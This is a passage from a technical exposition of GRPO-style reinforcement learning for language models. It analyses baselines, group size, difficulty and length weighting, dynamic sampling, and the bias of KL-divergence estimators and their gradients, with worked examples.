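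Without a KL penalty in the objective, the factor only shortens each step, and a higher learning rate compensates. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* therefore treats GRPO and RLOO as practically equivalent, and *Le Critique* (2026) calls the group mean technically biased but not too problematic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

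With a KL penalty, the factor changes the final policy. GRPO's KL term is outside the advantage, so the factor shrinks the reward gradient but not the penalty's gradient. The policy therefore settles where it would if β were G/(G − 1) times as large, or 8/7 times for G = 8. In the two-answer question with β = 1, the optimum falls from π(a) = 0.405 to 0.401 with groups of 64, 0.375 with groups of eight, and 0.292 with groups of two. If the penalty were inside the reward, as in PPO, the optimum would not move.

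This correction applies to variants that only subtract the mean, such as Dr. GRPO. GRPO itself also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction. Leave-one-out advantages are larger by a factor of G/(G − 1), and so is their standard deviation, so the normalised advantages are the same either way, as *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves. The standard deviation then sets the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

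### The gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed how noisy the leave-one-out estimate is. They showed that it is a U-statistic, a type of estimate that Wassily Hoeffding studied in 1948. A U-statistic of order two takes a function of two observations and averages it over every pair in the sample. Here the observations are responses with their rewards, and the function is

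½ · (r_i − r_j) · ( ∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j) ).

Each pair with different rewards makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, three of the six pairs have different rewards. Each of these three contributes 0.5 in the two-answer question, so the average over all six is 0.25, as in the table.

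Hoeffding's theory splits such an estimate into three uncorrelated parts. The first is the true gradient. The second is the error that an "oracle" would make if it used the prompt's true expected reward as the baseline. The third is the extra error from estimating that baseline with the group. The mean squared error is therefore

V/G + O(S/G²),

where V is the oracle's variance with one response and S is the average squared length of ∇log π. The extra error shrinks faster than the oracle's own, so a large group loses almost nothing by not knowing the expected reward. For the two-answer question at π(a) = 0.2, the variances work out as follows:

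| G | No baseline | Leave-one-out | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0512 | 0.0544 | 0.0288 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.0187 | 0.0144 |
| 8 | 0.0128 | 0.0081 | 0.0072 |
| 64 | 0.0016 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |

With two responses, the group baseline is slightly worse than no baseline. With eight, its variance is 13% above the oracle's, and with 64 it is 1.4% above. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models when they measured gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions for three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The group baseline was close to the oracle with eight responses and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 and 64.

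They also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better than the group's average reward. The proof assumes that the squared length of ∇log π is uncorrelated with the reward. This assumption fails for the two-answer question, where ∇log π is 0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for the wrong one. In that case, a fixed baseline of 0.8 removes the variance entirely. The result also has little bearing on PPO's critic, whose baseline can differ from token to token.

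### Choosing the group size

With B prompts per update, there is another source of noise, because different prompts have different gradients. The error becomes

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²),

where c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, c₂ is the oracle's variance and c₃ comes from estimating the baseline. If the total number of responses N = BG is fixed, this equals (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/N. Larger groups improve the baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. The minimum is at G = √(c₃/c₁), which does not depend on N or on the length of training. Zhou and colleagues call this a scaling law for the group size.

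The law gives the group size that minimises an upper bound on how far the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. That group size need not minimise the shortfall itself. The bound requires bounded rewards, a smooth objective, suitable learning rates and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall. In the two-answer question, the squared gradient divided by the shortfall is p²(1 − p). This is 0.032 at p = 0.2 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.01, so a multiple small enough to hold for hard questions makes the bound very loose. The main analysis also leaves out the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the importance ratios. An appendix adds them, but with the division the gradient is a U-statistic only in the limit of large groups.

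The training experiments are weaker evidence than the gradient measurements. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with 1,024 responses per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. A group size of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per setting, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 responses and 128 for 4,096. The law predicts no such change, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of training prompts caused it. Noise could also explain it, because accuracy at the smallest budget was 76.8% with groups of 4, 74.9% with 8 and 77.5% with 16. These gaps between neighbouring sizes are about as large as those between the best and worst sizes elsewhere in the results.

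### Groups with equal rewards

When every response in a group has the same reward, GRPO's formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. Implementations therefore add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes only the gradient of the KL term.

With a 0/1 reward and success rate p, the probability of such a group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ:

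| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

Groups whose rewards are all the same don't bias the leave-one-out gradient estimate, because the mixed groups make up for them. In the two-answer question with p = 0.01 and G = 8, the true gradient is 0.0099. About one group in 13 has mixed rewards, and nearly all of those have exactly one right answer. Their leave-one-out estimate is 0.125, about 13 times the true gradient. Most of the sampling therefore produces no learning, and the few mixed groups produce large steps.

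If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. At a success rate of 0.01, 64 responses have a 47% chance of including at least one right answer, whether they all go to one question or are spread over eight equally hard ones.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, using groups of five answers per question. With a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the model matched the correct answer exactly on 27.1% of held-out questions after at most 180 steps. With two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words, it did so on 30.5% and 30.7%. The exact-match reward gave the lowest score with all three random seeds, and the researchers suspect that groups in which every answer received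 the same reward contributed to this.

They did not record how many groups had equal rewards, but their success rates give a lower limit. Early in training, about 4.5% of responses matched exactly. If every question had that success rate, 79% of groups of five would be all wrong, and variation between questions can only raise this share. Their explanation is therefore plausible, although the experiment doesn't isolate it. Partial credit also changes the objective, since the optimal policy for word overlap may differ from the optimal policy for exact matches.

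### Dynamic sampling

DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO, keeps the reward unchanged. Its dynamic sampling discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. *What Broke & Why* recommends dynamic sampling when the share of groups whose responses all get the same reward is rising and the developer can't make the task easier.

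A prompt with success rate p passes the filter with probability q = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, so the batch contains a larger share of medium-difficulty prompts than the training set. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.01 and half have 0.5. With groups of eight, the hard prompts make up only 7% of the filtered batch.

This doesn't change the direction of the expected reward gradient, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway. A hard prompt appears in the batch q times as often, but its average gradient when it does appear is 1/q times as large, so the two effects cancel. The whole reward gradient grows by a factor of 1.9 in this example, because the sampler draws 1.9 groups for each one it keeps. Dynamic sampling uses this extra computation to give each update a steady number of informative groups.

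Dynamic sampling does weaken the KL penalty, because the discarded groups would have contributed to it. For a given prompt, the penalty falls to roughly q times its former strength relative to the reward. With p = 0.01 and G = 8, that is about 8%, so the policy can move much further from π_ref on very hard prompts, and also on very easy ones. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the problem arises only when a developer adds dynamic sampling to an algorithm that has one.

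### Whether the advantage is biased

The same selection of mixed groups explains a claim that seems to contradict the 1 − 1/G result. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO's advantage, without the division by the standard deviation, with the true advantage r − p. The paper states that the mean error over all groups is zero, and it finds a bias only after excluding equal-reward groups. A mixed group on a hard prompt must contain at least one right answer, so its mean reward tends to be higher than p and its advantages tend to be too low. On easy prompts the error has the opposite sign. The paper concludes that GRPO underweights right answers on hard prompts and penalises wrong answers on easy prompts too little.

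Groups of four with p = 0.2 show where the errors come from:

| Response | True advantage | Group mean, all groups | Group mean, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.605 | 0.806 |
| Wrong | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.307 | −0.410 |

For right answers, the shortfall comes almost entirely from the factor of 1 − 1/G, which leave-one-out removes. Selection mainly affects wrong answers, whose penalty is too large in mixed groups. All-wrong groups give no penalty, which brings the average over all groups to −0.15, again three quarters of the true value. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues describe the advantage in a selected set of groups, while the 1 − 1/G factor applies to the average gradient. Discarding the other groups doesn't change that gradient's direction, so we can't conclude from the conditional bias alone that GRPO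 gives hard prompts less weight than the exact gradient of expected reward does.

The proposed correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy. When a group's accuracy is below the estimate, HA-DW increases the advantages of right answers and reduces the penalties on wrong ones. It does the reverse for groups above the estimate. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 49.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-8B. On the benchmark split by difficulty, the gain came from hard problems.

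These gains may not come from correcting the bias. With a 0/1 reward, HA-DW's weights depend only on whether a response is right and on how the group's accuracy compares with the running estimate. So for on-policy samples, the expected gradient for each prompt is still a multiple of the gradient of that prompt's success rate, and HA-DW changes only the multiple. In effect, it reweights prompts by difficulty, which could improve test scores even if the original gradient were unbiased.

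## Dividing by the standard deviation and by the length

GRPO's formula also weights prompts by difficulty, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then divides each response's summed token loss by the response's length, which weights the responses to a prompt by their length. Both divisions change the average gradient, unlike subtracting a valid baseline. To isolate their effects, we mostly ignore the KL penalty and assume one update per batch. With a penalty, dividing by the standard deviation also changes the final policy.

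### The arcsine objective

With a 0/1 reward, a prompt's expected reward is its success rate p, and the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1−p)). In a large group, the sample mean and standard deviation are close to these values. The average gradient for the prompt is then

E_π[ (r − p)/√(p(1−p)) · ∇log π ] = ∇p / √(p(1−p)).

Dividing the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by the standard deviation √(p(1−p)) gives the gradient of 2·arcsin√p, because the derivative of 2·arcsin√p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). Over many prompts, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin√p instead of the average success rate.

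GRPO weights a small change in a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.01, and it is the same for p and 1 − p. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions count for more than they do in the expected reward.

Other algorithms weight questions differently. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the objective from the choice of advantage. REINFORCE without a baseline maximises the success rate p, and rejection sampling, which finds correct answers and trains the model to imitate them, maximises something close to log p. The weight for log p is 1/p, or 100 at a success rate of 0.01, so GRPO gives hard questions much less weight than rejection sampling does.

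For a single prompt, p and 2·arcsin√p have the same maximum, at p = 1. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes this for an arcsine transform of a related reward, and adds that the transform could still change the path that training takes. With many prompts, one network determines all the success rates, and raising one may lower another. Suppose an update would raise one question's success rate from 50% to 52% and lower another's from 1% to 0.5%. The sum of the success rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points. With GRPO's weights, however, the gain is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 and the loss is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, so GRPO moves the policy in the opposite direction.

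Hard questions can have a high weight and still contribute less to the gradient than questions of medium difficulty. In the two-answer question, the gradient of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1−p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves √(p(1−p)), which is only about five times smaller.

### Small groups weaken the weighting

Groups in practice are often too small for these weights to be accurate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the gradient for a group of any size. If k of the G answers are right, it is

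( √(k(G−k)) / G ) · ( average ∇log π of the right answers − average ∇log π of the wrong answers ).

The first factor is the group's standard deviation. The second averages to ∇p/(p(1−p)) whatever k is, as long as the group is mixed. A prompt's exact weight is therefore the average of √(k(G−k))/G over all possible groups, divided by p(1−p):

| Success rate | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 64 | Large-group limit |
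|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.47 | 4.34 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

With groups of two, there is no difficulty weighting. Vojnovic and Yun show that each advantage is then the sign of the difference between the two rewards. With 0/1 rewards, the difference is already −1, 0 or 1, so dividing by the standard deviation only changes the step size.

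With groups of eight, a 1% question gets 1.4 times the weight of a 50% question, rather than five times. This is because almost every mixed group from the hard question has exactly one right answer, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33 when the true value is 0.10. In general, the weight of the hardest questions approaches √(G−1). In the example with the 50% and 1% questions, the gain would count for 0.037 and the loss for 0.013 with groups of eight, so GRPO would push in the same direction as the expected reward.

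Yang and colleagues find that dividing by the standard deviation rescales but does not remove the bias they measured in mixed groups. The table covers all groups, so it already accounts for that bias.

Bay and Yearick treat the difference from the large-group limit as a loss of fidelity. They calculate that a question with a 5% success rate needs 69 responses to reach 95% of its large-group gradient, and reaches only 54% with eight. This justifies larger groups only if the goal is to maximise the arcsine objective. If the goal is to maximise expected reward, small groups have the advantage of more even weights, although their gradients are noisier.

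They also estimate the effect of this division on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They treat each problem as a separate one-parameter question and calculate how much of the total gradient comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raises the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

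### Mroueh's analysis of repeated updates

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewrites GRPO's objective as a contrast between right and wrong answers. In a large group, where p is the probability of a right answer, a right answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.2 these are 2 and −0.5, so each right answer counts four times as much as each wrong one. At p = 0.8 the ratio is reversed. Mroueh attributes this adaptive weighting to the standardised advantage, but the ratio comes entirely from subtracting the mean. At p = 0.2, subtracting the mean gives 0.8 and −0.2, and dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies both by 2.5, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

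Mroueh then studies what happens to the success rate over many rounds of training with a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty and no clipping. In each round, the policy fully maximises its objective, with the standard deviation fixed at its value from the previous round. The solution resembles the exact optimum, except that the reward is divided by that standard deviation:

odds of p_n = odds of p_ref · exp( 1 / ( β √( p_{n−1}(1−p_{n−1}) + ε ) ) )

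Here p_n is the success rate after round n, p_ref is the reference policy's success rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the two-answer question with β = 1, the success rate goes from 0.2 to 0.753, then to 0.717 and 0.697, and settles at 0.681. The success rate at the exact optimum is 0.405.

The exponent is always positive, so the success rate ends above p_ref. Mroueh calls this success amplification. The exact objective has the same property, so this isn't an advantage specific to GRPO.

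The success rate doesn't always settle. Mroueh reports divergent behaviour at β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001. With ε = 0.00001, the formula takes the success rate from 0.001 to 0.35 in the first round and back to 0.0015 in the second. A low success rate means a small standard deviation and therefore a large boost, which disappears once the success rate has risen. Jumps this large depend on fully maximising the objective in every round. If training takes small steps and recomputes the standard deviation between them, it can slow down as the success rate rises.

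To test the theory, Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. The average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but questions that the reference model never solved barely improved. The success rate went quickly to 100% on some questions and oscillated on others, as the formula allows. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least exp(20), about 500 million, so nearly every question that the reference model sometimes solves should end close to 100%. Mroueh attributes the shortfall to computational and statistical errors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that success rates rise, but is little evidence of whether the formula predicts their final values.

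### Scaling as an adaptive step size

A common defence of the division is that it adapts the step size to each question. Bay and Yearick cite an analysis of this kind, which relates the standard deviation to the local curvature of the objective. The defence is appealing for the two-answer question, where the gradient without the division is tiny when p is close to zero, so learning starts very slowly.

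We can calculate how much training time the division saves if groups are large and the policy follows the average gradient. One unit of training is one step at a learning rate of 1, and we halve the learning rate of the version with the division so that both versions take equal steps at a success rate of p = 0.5. Starting from 1%, the success rate takes 108 units to reach 50% without the division and 39 with it. Starting from 20%, it takes 6.5 units without the division and 6 with it, so the division helps mainly on hard questions. With groups of eight, the speed-up can't exceed about 1.4, because that is the largest ratio between the two versions' weights.

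The division also makes the noise in the gradient similar across prompts if ∇log π is about the same size on every prompt, because the noise is then roughly proportional to √(p(1−p)), the standard deviation. Statisticians have long used the arcsine as a variance-stabilising transform for the same reason. But the division multiplies a prompt's signal and its noise by the same factor, so the estimate for that prompt is no more reliable. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* leaves a formal connection between variance stabilisation and stable training to future work.

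The main problem with the defence is that a step size shouldn't change what the algorithm optimises. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number leaves its direction and its zeros unchanged. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation scales each prompt's gradient by a different number before summing, which can reverse the total's direction, as in the example with the 50% and 1% questions. It acts purely as a step size only when there is one prompt, or when the prompts don't require conflicting changes to the same parameters. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as PPO implementations usually do, adapts the step size without weighting prompts by difficulty.

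Bay and Yearick's training simulation has no such competition between prompts, because each of its 6,000 prompts has its own parameter. The starting success rates are drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. One would expect this difference from faster learning on hard questions, but the simulation can't show whether a language model would lose accuracy on other questions in exchange. Part of the difference may also come from larger steps overall. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles each mixed group's gradient.

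The defence is even weaker when rewards can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose seven responses score 0.80 and one scores 0.81. The best response has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 difference is noise in a reward model, GRPO takes a large step in a random direction.

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, call this low-variance amplification. They train models to follow instructions with up to six requirements and reward each response by the fraction it satisfies. Their method limits the size of advantages and makes several other changes, and it improves strict compliance by up to 5.0% over GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B. None of the variants they compare removes only the division, so their results don't show how much harm it does.

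### Dividing by the length

GRPO divides ∇log π(y), which is a sum over the response's tokens, by the number of tokens, |y|. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, its ∇log π(y) is multiplied by −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and by −0.001 if it has 1,000, so each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. If two right answers of these lengths have the same advantage, each token of the shorter one gets ten times the reinforcement. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

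The division also makes the baseline invalid. A baseline c becomes c/|y|, which depends on the response, so its contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. This can make a wrong answer more probable. Suppose the policy has three possible responses to a question, each with its own adjustable score, and that their probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The table gives the gradient for each score, with the expected reward of 0.2 as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation:

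| Response | Probability | Advantage | Gradient without length division | Gradient with length division, × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

With the division, the long wrong answer gains probability even though its advantage is negative. The penalty on the short wrong answer is so much larger that probability moves from it to both other answers.

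In this example, the effect is temporary. Once the short wrong answer is rare, the long one also starts to lose probability to the right answer, and the policy still ends up always answering correctly. In a language model, however, the responses share parameters, so a tendency to write more when the answer is likely to be wrong could spread to other questions, including ones the model never answers correctly.

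### Three ways of averaging the loss

An implementation has to combine the token losses from many responses into one number. GRPO's original formula averages within each response, then across responses. DAPO divides the sum of all token losses by the total number of tokens, so every token has the same weight. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length. The table gives the factor that multiplies a response's advantage and its ∇log π(y) for a batch with an average length of 500 tokens and a constant of 3,000. It leaves out the division by the number of responses.

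| Averaging | 100-token response | 1,000-token response | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | Reward minus the current success rate, divided by length |
| Over all tokens in the batch | 1/500 | 1/500 | Expected reward, with smaller steps when responses are long |
| By a constant | 1/3,000 | 1/3,000 | Expected reward |

The last column assumes that the advantage only subtracts a baseline. Also dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation changes "expected reward" to the arcsine objective. When the average is taken within each response, the baseline is part of the target, so the target moves as the success rate changes.

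Averaging over all tokens treats the responses in a batch equally, but the denominator depends on the sampled lengths. In a large batch this causes little bias and mostly changes the step size. DAPO's published formula divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group, so each prompt's weight is inversely proportional to its average response length. A prompt whose responses average 2,000 tokens gets a quarter of the weight of one whose responses average 500. Hard questions tend to get longer responses, so this partly offsets the extra weight they get from dividing by the standard deviation.

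### Training without the divisions

Liu and colleagues remove both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and the loss is divided by a constant instead of the response length. They also drop the KL penalty, arguing that a checker stays reliable however far the policy moves from π_ref. Without the penalty, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of expected reward, up to a constant factor, when it makes one update per batch.

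One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from MATH, using a 0/1 reward. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but after it began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with similar accuracy. Response length also grew less under Dr. GRPO in a comparison using a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining.

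These results fit the predicted length bias, but the experiments remove both divisions at once. Dividing by the standard deviation puts more weight on hard questions, which usually get longer answers, so it may also have contributed to the growth in answer length.

Step size is another possible influence. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the standard deviation can shrink advantages by nearly a factor of three in groups of eight, and by up to a factor of ten in groups of 64 to 128. Omitting the length without replacing it with a constant increases the loss by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 30,000. Optimisers such as Adam compensate for a constant change in the size of the gradient, but not for one that varies from batch to batch.

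Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems, after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They don't report a matching GRPO run at this size, so the score shows that Dr. GRPO works but not that it is better than GRPO.

They suggest that length bias may also explain part of the growth in response length that DeepSeek saw when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many researchers had interpreted as the model learning to reason at greater length. Their own measurements on 500 MATH questions give this little support. They compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained it:

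| Responses | V3-Base, average characters | R1-Zero, average characters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If length bias had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown more than right ones, but both grew by about the same factor. The comparison isn't conclusive, because R1-Zero answers more questions correctly and the ones it still gets wrong are probably harder. The training may not have divided by length at all, since DeepSeek's V3 report gives a GRPO formula without that division.

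That formula and the one in *DeepSeekMath* are both called GRPO, although they weight responses differently. The way a library averages its loss can also differ from the algorithm's published formula. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues examined the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two other projects, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Their own code, built on the Oat library, divides by a constant. Two experiments that both report using GRPO or PPO may therefore have optimised different objectives. To compare them, a reader needs to know how each averaged the loss and whether it divided the advantages by a standard deviation.

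## Estimating the KL divergence and estimating its gradient

The analysis of GRPO's baseline assumed the exact gradient of the KL term, but GRPO doesn't use it. GRPO estimates the divergence from sampled tokens and differentiates the estimate, which gives a biased gradient even though the estimate itself is unbiased. Implementations also differ in which estimate they use and whether they put it in the reward or the loss, and these choices change the penalty's effect. One common combination minimises a different divergence, another has no effect on average, and a third can push the policy away from π_ref.

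### Three estimates of the value

For a response y sampled from π, let u = π_ref(y)/π(y). John Schulman described three estimates of KL(π‖π_ref) in a blog post that later papers cite:

k1 = −log u
k2 = ½(log u)²
k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the quantity whose average defines the divergence, so it is unbiased. It is negative for any response that π_ref favours more than π does, although the divergence itself never is. k3 adds u − 1, which averages to zero because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. k3 is therefore unbiased too, and it is never negative. The extra term cancels most of the noise in −log u when u is near 1. k2 is biased, but it is close to k3 when u is near 1, since both are then about ½(u − 1)².

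The table shows all three for the two-answer question, at the optimum for β = 1 and at the optimum for β = 0.1:

| π(a) | True KL | Estimate | If the sample is a | If the sample is b | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 0.109 | k1 | 0.705 | −0.295 | 0.109 | 0.49 |
| | | k2 | 0.248 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.10 |
| | | k3 | 0.199 | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.07 |
| 0.9998 | 1.607 | k1 | 1.609 | −8.39 | 1.607 | 0.13 |
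| | | k2 | 1.295 | 35.2 | 1.301 | 0.46 |
| | | k3 | 0.809 | 4,397 | 1.607 | 59 |

When the policy is close to π_ref, k3 is by far the best of the three estimators. When the policy is far from π_ref, half of k3's mean comes from the wrong answer, which the policy gives about once in 5,500 attempts. A batch of a few hundred samples usually won't include that answer, and the estimated divergence will then be 0.81, half its true value.

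Tang and Munos compared the estimates on random problems with 100 possible answers. k3 had a smaller average squared error than k1. k2 also beat k1 with few samples, but because k2 is biased, its error stopped shrinking as they added more samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn against treating k3 as strictly better than k1 in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025). The variance of u is the chi-square divergence of π_ref from π, which can be enormous or infinite when π gives almost no probability to something that π_ref still produces. The lower half of the table shows a mild case of this.

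### The two halves of the gradient

A good estimate of the divergence need not have a good gradient. The parameters affect the average of an estimate k in two ways. They change the value of k for each response, and they change how often the policy produces that response. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[ ∇k ] + E_π[ k · ∇log π ]

The first term comes from the integrand and the second from the sampling distribution. When a developer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the first term. When the developer subtracts k from the reward, the algorithm treats k as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, which gives only the second. Tang and Munos make this split, as do Shah and colleagues. Each placement omits one term, so it gives the full gradient only if the omitted term is zero.

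For k1, the gradient of the integrand is ∇log π, which averages to zero. The sampling half is therefore the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward, as PPO does, is correct. For the same reason, putting k1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. Its gradient doesn't contain π_ref, and it in effect subtracts β from every advantage, like a badly chosen baseline.

Differentiating k2 gives −log u · ∇log π, which is the same gradient for each sample as putting k1 in the reward. In expectation, this is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence and automatic differentiation drops one of the two terms in the gradient of its expectation. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result.

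Differentiating k3 gives (1 − u) · ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

−E_π[ u · ∇log π ] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, where its value estimates the reverse KL but its gradient estimates the gradient of the forward KL. The gradients from k3 in the loss and k3 in the reward must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, so k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

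The numbers below are these averages for the two-answer question, with the log-odds of the right answer as the parameter. A positive number means that the penalty lowers π(a).

| Placement | Average gradient | π(a) = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | −0.073 | 0.054 | 0.241 | 0.002 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.205 | 0.800 |
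| k3 in the reward | Reverse minus forward | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.036 | −0.798 |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At π(a) = 0.25, near the reference value of 0.2, the forward and reverse gradients are within 8% of each other, and the gradient from putting k3 in the reward almost cancels out. At π(a) = 0.9998, the forward gradient is about 440 times the reverse one, so the two penalties lead to different optimal policies.

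The second-to-last row also has the wrong sign in two places. When π(a) has fallen to 0.1, the penalty should raise it, but k3 in the reward lowers it further. k3 is positive whether a response has become too common or too rare, so subtracting it from the reward makes the response less probable either way. Here k3 is 0.307 for the right answer and 0.007 for the wrong one, so the answer that is already too rare receives the larger penalty. Above π(a) = 0.66 the error is reversed, because the wrong answer is now the rare one and k3 in the reward drives its probability towards zero.

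Tang and Munos give another reason to regard the effect of k3 in the loss as accidental. For any number λ, −log u + λ(u − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it as a loss gives λ times the forward-KL gradient. A developer who tuned λ to reduce the noise in the estimate would unintentionally change the strength of the penalty, and would remove it by setting λ = 0.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* compares the multipliers of ∇log π for each sample. The correct gradient has the multiplier −log u, while k3 in the loss has 1 − u, the first-order approximation around u = 1. The paper calls 1 − u "k3′ in reward", which differs from subtracting k3 itself from the reward. If a response has become ten times as probable as under π_ref, the correct multiplier is 2.3 and k3's is 0.9. If it has become a tenth as probable, they are −2.3 and −9. The k3 multiplier can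 never exceed 1, and a policy mostly samples responses that it has made more probable, so k3 in the loss is the weaker penalty in a typical batch. Rare samples with very large gradients compensate for this. At π(a) = 0.9998, nearly all of the forward-KL gradient comes from the one sample in 5,500 that gives the wrong answer.

### Responses of many tokens

Everything so far treats a response as a single choice, but implementations usually compute the estimate for each token and add up the results. A KL term in the loss then also leaves out the log-ratios of later tokens, which the exact gradient includes. Tang and Munos show that this happens even when the loss for each token has the correct gradient, because the sum includes only each token's own log-ratio.

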